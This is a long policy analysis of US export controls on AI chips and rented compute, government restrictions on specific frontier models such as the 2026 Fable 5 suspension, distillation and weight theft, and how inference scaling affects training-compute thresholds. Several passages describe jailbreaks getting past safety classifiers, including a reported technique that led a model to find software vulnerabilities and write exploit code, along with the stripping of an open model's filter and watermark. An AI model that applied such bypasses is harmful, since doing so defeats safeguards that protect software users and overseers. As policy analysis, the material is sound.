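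The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips to Chinese designs without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. The rule affects other countries too. Holland & Knight expect it to immediately disrupt many Israeli chip designers, who cannot qualify for the easier of the two approved categories.

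The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this gap. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app.

### Did the law already forbid renting?

BIS claims that some renting of computing power was illegal all along. In its view, the 2023 wording "for an entity" covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the sole user of a data centre's computing power or used more than half of it. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

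This surprised lawyers, because BIS had previously advised that renting was outside its export rules. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion. The post argues that the law gives BIS power over commodities, software and technology, and that renting out a computer supplies none of them. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new legislation. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

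BIS can more easily justify requiring licences for new shipments, because a supplier that sends chips to Malaysia has clearly exported something, and BIS has long required licences based on how buyers will use a product. It is harder to justify licences for an operator that already has the chips and only changes its customers. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would lift.

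That weakness matters because most of the chips Chinese companies rent are already installed. If a court accepted only BIS's power over shipments, the rule could stop the number of rented chips from growing but might not reduce it. An operator that ignored the February deadline would still risk its supply of new chips, which is a serious threat if it plans to expand but less so if its buildings are full.

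### How much time does the rule gain?

ChinaTalk measures the effect of an export rule as a delay in compute. If China's large clusters reach a given amount of total compute in June but would have reached it in March without the rule, the delay is three months. ChinaTalk's model includes chips inside China and chips rented abroad, but only those in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because frontier training needs large clusters.

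The delay depends mostly on how much compute rental the rule blocks. Each 10 percentage points of rented compute it blocks adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would require blocking somewhat more than half of rented compute, and blocking all of it would cause a delay of about a year.

If China lost a third of its frontier compute, it would have to increase the rest 1.5-fold to get back to where it was. That would take seven months if its compute doubles every year, and a year if it grows 1.5-fold annually. ChinaTalk's estimate is therefore plausible if China's frontier compute would grow fairly slowly, or if renting would otherwise have supplied more than a third of it by 2028. The estimate is too high if China can expand its own supply quickly.

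A delay in compute also causes a shorter delay in what models can do, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. If China's compute doubles each year and the rule sets it back six months, Chinese labs have about 30% less compute than they would have had. With a sixfold annual gain from better methods, the lag formula gives a delay in capability of just over two months. The Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months implies a delay of about a month and a half. Adding either figure to the present average lag of seven months gives a total close to the nine months that Tom's Hardware suggested.

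Two months is less than the headline estimate suggests, but still more than a quarter of the current lead. The rule also covers the computing companies use to serve customers, because its limit is low enough to include large deployments of finished models.

### Arguments against the controls

The most immediate doubt is whether the rule will be enforced. That job falls to the Commerce Department, though other parts of the government wrote the rule, and critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling earlier action against chip diversion. ChinaTalk also reports that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate chief executive Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diversion and espionage. Fedasiuk, who welcomes the rule, says everything will depend on enforcement.

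Renting should be easier to police than smuggling, because large data centres are few and hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks the overseas sites that probably serve Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor, southern Malaysia, hold about 94% of their compute. BIS could therefore enforce much of the rule by getting accurate answers about those three sites. Partial enforcement is also useful, since ChinaTalk's estimate rises steadily with the share of renting that the rule stops.

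The exemption for recommender systems makes enforcement harder. It requires that the computing serve no other purpose, but the same chips can train language models, and an inspector would need detailed records of their use to tell the difference. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which needs a great deal of computing to recommend videos. Other providers could copy any arrangement DayOne reaches. If BIS readily accepts claims that chips are used only for recommendations, much of the largest pool of rented computing could remain available.

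Another objection is that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Scharre accepts that they do, and he does not expect the controls to work forever. They also give chip makers in other countries a reason to remove American components from their factories so they can sell to China freely. In the short run, though, extra demand does little for a Chinese chip maker that cannot get the equipment to expand. The objection becomes stronger with time, because a control that gains a few months each year but brings forward the day when China no longer needs foreign chips could eventually lose more time than it gained. Restrictions on equipment matter at least as much as restrictions on chips because they determine how soon that day comes.

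The controls also reduce American companies' sales. Fedasiuk says that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI lab has its headquarters there. Much of that business may be unrelated to China, but the new licence requirement will still slow some of it. The loss is probably small at present, because chips are scarce and Nvidia can sell most of what it makes to other buyers. It would grow if supply caught up with demand. Data centre operators also have to check their customers more carefully. Fedasiuk expects this to cost little, because companies should already know whom they serve, but tracing the ownership of every customer's parent companies may take more work than he suggests.

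A deeper problem is that reaching a given capability takes less and less compute, which better enforcement cannot change. A cluster just below the rule's limit, with 757 H100s, can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. That is most of what DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, then two years from now the same cluster could train a model that would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Because the limit is based on performance, newer chips would not help a company get round it, but better methods would. BIS would have to lower the limit every year to keep the same capability out of reach, and would soon be licensing very small data centres.

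Supporters of the controls can reply that the aim is to keep China behind the frontier, which also keeps advancing. At any given level of efficiency, a lab with less compute can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. This is a good reason to expect American labs to keep some advantage. That advantage does not address worries about a particular capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, because Chinese labs would still reach it within months of the leaders.

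### Bills in Congress

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei urged Congress to pass three bills on chips and chip-making equipment, The National reports. The MATCH Act deals mainly with equipment and would press allied countries to match American restrictions. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. None had become law by then.

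The Chip Security Act addresses the main weakness of the present controls, which is that BIS depends heavily on what sellers and data centres tell it. Verified locations would reveal many chips that had gone to the wrong country, but BIS would still need the checks on customers to find out who was renting a chip that had stayed in Malaysia. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make it harder for a president to relax the controls, as happened with the H200.

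The Remote Access Security Act would settle the dispute over BIS's authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators back a Senate version, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule. All four bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, a few weeks before the deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

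## When does it help to restrict access to the trained model?

Chip controls and compute thresholds apply to training, but a developer that can download a finished model does not have to train one. Scharre therefore argues that limits on compute work better alongside limits on models. He projects that a Chinese developer limited to chips from 2020 would pay ten times as much as its rivals to train a frontier model in 2027. If someone publishes the weights of such a model, that developer would not have to pay for training, though it would still need some chips to run the model.

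Restricting access to a model is also less effective when compute is not restricted. If a rival has plenty of chips, withholding a model only delays the rival until it trains its own.

In March 2024, Scharre worried that Chinese labs would download advanced American models. Two years later, the leading open-weight models that AISI tested for their ability to carry out cyberattacks were Chinese. The US government can forbid American companies to publish a model, but it has no such power over Chinese companies like Zhipu and DeepSeek. American limits on models therefore restrict access only to abilities that no published model from any country has yet.

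### Why cheaper training makes publication more likely

As the cost of matching a model falls, more developers can afford to do it, and it becomes more likely that one of them will publish the result. Scharre notes that Meta and Stability AI have both published models. In language and image generation, he finds, an open version has followed the original breakthrough in as little as seven months. Pilz and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth as much.

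Suppose each developer that can afford to train a certain model has a 5% chance of publishing it, independently of the others. With three such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 20 developers it is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. The number of developers could grow quickly as training gets cheaper. If a model costs $140 million to train today, and each year methods improve sixfold and chips 1.4-fold, matching it will cost $17 million after one year and $2 million after two.

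The 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure probably rises over time. The first developer to reach a capability can charge for it, so it has a strong reason to keep the weights secret. A developer that arrives when several rivals already sell something similar gives up less by publishing its weights, and may gain users or a reputation. Once one developer publishes, anyone can copy the files, and access to the capability is no longer restricted.

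### From hosted access to vetted users

Scharre notes that since 2019 many leading developers have moved to hosted access, which lets customers use a model over the internet without getting its weights. The developer can then watch for misuse, add safeguards and close accounts. Pilz and colleagues stress that publishing the weights is irreversible. After Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion, researchers quickly disabled the content filter and removed the watermark that marked its pictures as AI-generated.

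Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Users look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. Developers respond with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many requests that were probably harmless. As a result, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers usually produces harmless answers. But the classifiers also block legitimate work, such as looking for flaws in one's own software.

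A stricter option is for the developer to admit only users it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and in June with Claude Mythos 5, which it gave to a few partners in its Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a developer can sell the public most of a model's capabilities and keep the most dangerous ones for a few users. OpenAI also restricted the cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model.

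Developers choose these limits themselves and can drop them when a competitor releases something similar. A legal control on weights takes part of that choice away.

### The weight control of January 2025

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally refuse applications for destinations other than 18 allies. Companies headquartered in the United States or those 18 countries could store weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security requirements. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology.

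BIS considered model weights even harder to control than chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. A single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because it saw no benefit in controlling smaller models. Companies had already stored the weights of those models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models.

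If Epoch AI's estimate and McCandlish's statement are right, the trigger would not have covered many later models, including GPT-5 and most of the Claude models released in 2026. BIS had partly allowed for this, and said it would consider better measures of capability as they appeared.

The rule exempted open-weight models. It also let a company train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations (in some cases more), and export the result freely while keeping it private. BIS called this a relatively small amount of additional training. At Olmo 3 prices, 2 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $28 million, and they are six to seven times as many as DeepSeek used for the final run of V3.

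Another exemption was meant for closed models less capable than the best open one, since there is little reason to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded. The idea is sensible, but the legal text exempted any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model, and that number falls as training methods improve. Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ and scored lower would still have needed a licence on a literal reading, although BIS meant to exempt it. Comparing test scores directly would have avoided the problem.

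The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet. BIS wanted people everywhere to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. But the rule also left foreign developers free to collect a controlled model's outputs and train on them.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because BIS abandoned it on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The remote access rule of November 2026 formally removed the control on model weights along with the rest of the rule, as Holland & Knight explain.

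### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

By then the government had restricted access to particular models in another way. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

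Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

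According to Anthropic, the government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit.

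Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but it named the models it had tested and says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which makes the claim harder to invent. If the claim is right, the order did not keep any dangerous ability from foreign users, because they could get the same help from models it did not cover.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but kept the licence requirement for everyone else (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (letter quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, while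 Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted partners.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models for testing, share information about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

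### Is answering a question an export?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports.

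Both powers concern exports, but a customer in Paris could use Fable 5 without its weights being sent abroad. An essay on a Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from another country. Experts quoted in the Miami Herald doubted that the rules cover remote access to a model. The dispute resembles the one over rented chips, where BIS also claims that a service falls under a law written for goods and technology. In January 2025 BIS chose not to restrict remote access to models, but 17 months later the Commerce Department required a licence for it.

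On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department to confirm its legal basis and explain how it evaluates models (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a clear process based on technical evidence.

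A clearer process would need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would have mattered most in June because, according to Anthropic, the Amazon technique added almost nothing to what other models offered, so it would have scored low.

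Speed is the best argument for the government's approach. Officials who have just heard of a possible danger may want to stop access first and investigate afterwards, which they can do with a hosted model but could not have done by sending a letter about an open-weight one. But the order also cut off the security teams using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws, and it took two weeks to restore access for some of them.

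### Copying and theft

Restricting access to a model is also less useful if others can copy it. They can do this through distillation, which trains another model on the original's answers and needs no other access to the original. Going by Ho's estimate of the data needed, the computing to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model costs about $1,100. The final training run of V3, the model that DeepSeek built R1 from, cost about 5,000 times as much. Whoever makes the copy also has to pay for the answers and needs a reasonably good model to start from, and the copy will be weaker than the original.

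Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including skills that distillation would miss, and can train away its safeguards. The weights of even the largest open models fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a leading model cost $140 million to train, the thief avoids that cost and the cost of the experiments that led up to it.

When better methods quickly make training cheaper, security matters most in the first months after a model is trained, including the time before it goes on sale. The weights are valuable to a thief then because nobody else can produce an equivalent model yet. Within a year or two, a competent rival can afford to train one, so the old weights are no longer worth stealing.

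The most effective way to limit distillation is to sell fewer answers. A rival cannot train on the outputs of Mythos 5 if it has no access to them. But the developer needs revenue from customers to fund its next model, so it will rarely withhold a general-purpose model for long. In 2026, American labs made the models they did sell harder to distil, and Anthropic disclosed cases of Chinese companies distilling Claude. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5. Its stated reason was to study jailbreaks, but such records could also help it recognise customers who are collecting outputs for training.

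The US government mostly relied on chip rules and on accusations such as the one Michael Kratsios made against Moonshot. The November rule on remote access may cover some intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies it to chips for a foreign data centre if the data centre's non-Chinese customer provides AI models to a Chinese company. A supplier that knows of such an arrangement may need a licence. But the rule regulates the supply of chips and does not forbid a developer from selling a model's answers.

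Government policy on theft weakened in one respect. The Diffusion Rule would have made secure storage a condition for keeping the most advanced model weights in many foreign data centres. BIS had set January 2026 as the date for some of those requirements, but said before then that it would not enforce the rule. Anthropic's June commitments are voluntary and cover testing and jailbreaks.

### What the delay is for

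Even a well-enforced restriction stops working once another developer builds an equally capable model and publishes it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, concluded in 2025 that governments should stop hoping to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely. She wants them to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a model and its spread to almost everyone. The buffer is similar to the capability lag but may last longer, because it ends when the capability is widely available rather than when the first follower succeeds.

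Bernardi and colleagues made a related argument earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling which models exist and who has them becomes less feasible as more developers build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They propose also adopting policies that reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that could mean prosecuting people who sell attack tools, fixing the hospital's software, and keeping backups so that it can reopen quickly.

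Restriction and adaptation work well together when the developer gives defenders the model first, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. If attackers have to wait six months for an open-weight model with similar skills, software companies can use Mythos 5 during that time to find flaws that such a model would later reveal. Withholding the model from defenders too delays attackers just as long, but leaves defenders less able to use the time. Fable 5's classifiers have this effect on people outside the programme. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need help finding flaws as much as a large company does, but is less likely to be a vetted partner.

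The delay from restricting access is less useful where defences take a long time to prepare, as in biology. A delay of a few months may end before the defences are ready, which is a reason to restrict access more tightly but also not to rely on restriction alone. This is a weakness in Toner's argument, because a government that plans to adapt may find out too late that it cannot.

### The case for open release

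BIS gave many of the arguments for open models when it exempted them in January 2025. Small research groups can use them to study safety and to develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies can use them to build products that the leading developers lack the expertise for, such as many of the best translation services. Governments and independent researchers can examine the risks directly. BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the dangers "for now", partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

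Another argument for open models is that they limit the concentration of power. If rising costs leave frontier research to a few rich companies, as Scharre expects, universities and start-ups can still work with open models. Meta and others promoted open release as a way to make competition more equal. Pilz and colleagues add that the first developer to reach a capability may gain advantages, such as a large base of users, that last after rivals have caught up technically. Open models make it harder for that developer to use those advantages to control who can use AI.

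Supporters of restriction answer that researchers do not need a public download. A developer could give vetted researchers access to the weights, and governments could help universities pay for computing. Scharre mentions an American pilot programme that provides such help, though he expects it only to soften the effect of rising costs. Supporters of open release can reply that vetting lets the developer decide who examines its product, and that the developer may turn away the critics most likely to find something wrong.

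The suspension of Fable 5 strengthened the case for open models among users who worry about depending on a foreign company or government. Customers around the world lost the model in one evening because of an order they could not appeal. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers could have kept using it. But a government facing a real emergency would see that independence as a danger, because it could not take the model back.

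Both sides often judge a release by what it adds to models that people can already download. BIS used this test for its exemption, and Anthropic uses a similar one for jailbreaks. The test works well for a single decision, because withholding a model weaker than a published one protects nobody. It is less reliable over a series of releases, because each developer can publish a model slightly better than the last open one and correctly claim to have added little risk, until the best open model has a capability that none of them would have released in one step. A government that wants to avoid this has to decide in advance which capabilities it would restrict and test new models for them.

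## Do rules on training still work when capability comes from running models longer?

Rules on training assume that a model gets most of its capability before anyone uses it. Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by having a trained model use more computation on each task.

### How extra computing improves an answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token it produces, so longer answers take more computing. A reasoning model produces extra tokens for intermediate steps, which help it break up a problem, correct mistakes and try another approach before it answers. Software can also run a model many times on one question and choose among the answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, the company published a chart showing that the model's score on a mathematics test rose with the computing used per question.

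The benefit of running a model longer depends on the task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects it to be largest where software can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, and where the task would take a person a long time. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites an estimate that a model without reasoning would need about ten times as much training compute to match a similar model with reasoning on three science and mathematics tests.

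### What a training total now includes

Models learn to reason at length mostly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt practice problems. Generating these attempts is inference, so a growing share of training compute goes to running the model.

Reinforcement learning can account for a large share of training compute. Ord's revised essay *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. If another developer split 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly between the two phases, its model would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP under a law that counts both phases, but not under one that counts only pre-training.

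Two models trained with the same total compute can also differ in capability, depending on how that compute is split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Ord thinks Grok 4 gained little from its extra reinforcement learning, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that developers have probably become more efficient at it since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models support Epoch AI, because they show reinforcement learning raising scores more than a bigger pre-training run did.

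Developers can also run a model at length to produce good training data, then train a new model to give similar answers with less computing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game of Go by repeating this process. Searching through possible moves made its network play better than it could alone, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search. After 40 days, the network alone had an estimated rating of 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional, and with the search it reached 5,185.

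Ord thinks it is uncertain whether this will work for language models, and that it might work only in fields such as mathematics and coding. If it does, the final model could be strong even when users run it briefly. A threshold would then reliably cover the model only if the law counted the computing used to produce the training data, as EU law does.

### A training budget traded for an inference budget

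Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but its own token counts imply 14-fold.)

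A smaller model uses less computing per token, so the difference in computing is not as great. The table is based on the assumptions that both models have about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, and that running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Parameters | 290 billion | 91 billion |
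| Tokens to score 70% | 111,300 | 1.6 million |
| Compute to take the test once | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training and uses an extra 2.3 × 10¹⁷ each time it takes the test. It uses less compute overall until it has taken the test about 40 million times, which amounts to nearly 8 billion questions. A company with hundreds of millions of users could pass that number within weeks, so it has good reason to train the larger model. Someone who wants help with a few cyberattacks will never ask that many questions, so the smaller model uses less compute for their purposes.

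The token counts are rough, because they compare groups of models with different release dates and many of the training figures are outside estimates. But they fit an older result. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found that developers could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

### How far can the trade go?

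Ord's essay suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute, so a 10,000-fold increase is worth a factor of about 600.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks this worry is weakened. The post's exchange rate between training and inference compute is almost the same as Ord's, but the two disagree about how far inference can keep substituting for training. In every half-year of Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number. Epoch AI also says in *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* that the substitution works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

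However, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time on most of the tests. OpenAI also showed that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla's data does not include repeated sampling, where software runs a model many times and keeps the best result.

On harder tasks, models with more training seem to gain more from additional tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one did. The smaller model gained more on an easier test of tool use.

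There is therefore good evidence for a gain equivalent to ten times the training compute, but not for a thousandfold gain. Even a tenfold gain is as large as the gap between the EU's threshold and California's, which is ten times higher.

### What it costs to use a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of running whole tests, so its figures include the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and tracked the models that offered the best score for the money. The price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year.

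| Test | Annual fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The interval for software's effect is wide enough to include a rise in price. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute about a threefold annual fall in price for open-weight models to better algorithms. Competition between sellers probably caused some of the remaining fall.

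Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends are possible because better scores can require far more computing. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The estimates for record-setting models are less certain because each test had only five to seven such models.

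*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers list prices across the whole market rather than only the best deals. Adjusted for capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Buyers care more about the price of a finished task, and the data does not show whether that price rose or fell. One of Zhu's series rises 36% a year, another more than doubles, and a third falls 38%, but the margin of error for each includes zero change. In the paper's November version, Zhu withdrew a result on task prices that had appeared in the first version, published in August.

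The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu's series also include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI's researchers used to estimate that the cost of a given level of performance fell roughly thirteenfold a year. Zhu's result therefore does not contradict theirs. A buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model has probably saved a great deal, but nobody has shown that the typical task became cheaper across the market.

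### Thresholds, chips and prices

Existing thresholds do not count inference after release. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds no mention of it in the EU's threshold, President Biden's revoked order or the UK's voluntary approach. A developer could train a model below a threshold and let customers make up for the lost capability by running it longer.

Ord considers adding inference to the threshold, but objects that the same model would then be above or below it depending on how someone used it, so the law would regulate uses instead of models. He suggests a second, lower threshold instead, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Since nearly all leading models now reason, this would lower the threshold for most of them. Scher's draft treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which would restrict how much reinforcement learning someone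 could add to an existing model.

Capability tests avoid the problem if testers let the model run for as long as a determined user would. A shorter test could miss dangerous capabilities that a longer run would reveal.

Running models longer has mixed effects on chip controls. Ord points out that if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. A Chinese company that matches an American model's scores may still lack the chips to serve as many customers or run as many automated researchers. But a company can spread inference over several sites, including ones too small for frontier training, which also makes it harder for governments to track.

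Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that chip controls could become useless if progress depended on new ideas or data instead of scale, because demand for chips might then fall and leave them plentiful. So far the opposite has happened. GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Caputo also allowed for this outcome and suggested that chips designed for inference could become the new bottleneck.

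High prices can limit access without any law. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best capabilities may become concentrated among users with large budgets, and note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one demonstration of o3 in December 2024. Few people could pay that, but if prices fell five- to tenfold a year, the same result would cost $30 to $120 two years later. Epoch AI uses this argument to dispute Ord's view that inference costs will be a lasting burden.

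Price is also a poor way to choose who gets access, because it excludes a volunteer who maintains security software before it excludes a criminal gang. AISI's long simulated attacks cost at most about $85 each, which would not deter anyone expecting a ransom.

Ord expects expensive inference to make stolen or published weights somewhat less valuable, since whoever has them must still pay to run the model. His revised report adds an exception for people who need only a few answers, for example about acquiring a chemical weapon. Longer runs let weaker models perform well enough for these people, so more of the models already in circulation could help them.

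### Training needs a huge cluster, but use does not

Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs can run on a few. Training takes so many because it has to process trillions of tokens within months, while answering one user takes only enough chips to hold the model's weights in memory. A terabyte of weights fits on 13 H100s, or on fewer of the newer chips that have more memory. Additional chips mainly let more people use the model at once.

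Long reasoning does not change this for a single user. Suppose the smaller model in the worked example used 10,000 times as many tokens as the larger one, or about 1.1 billion. This would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One server with eight H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed would finish in three days, for about $1,100 at Olmo 3 prices. The model might not benefit from all those tokens, but the user could get enough hardware to generate them.

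*The Closing Window* concentrates on preventing dangerous training because governments could control the use of a dangerous model only by detecting forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, on even small clusters, or by verifying that those clusters ran only approved models.

Barnett also responds to the worry about inference by arguing that a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference may need a large cluster that governments already monitor. This is persuasive for activities that need many copies of a model, such as automating AI research or attacking thousands of companies at once, but not for a person who needs one good answer and can wait three days for it.

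### Proposals to govern use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies with large data centres already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Reinforcement learning may make training harder to identify because much of it consists of inference. The signals also reveal little about whether a model is writing a harmless program or code for an attack.

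*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. That is a low standard, as Ansari acknowledges, because a product that works for willing customers can still fail against someone trying to evade it. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although the platform's own controls may survive. The readiness ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

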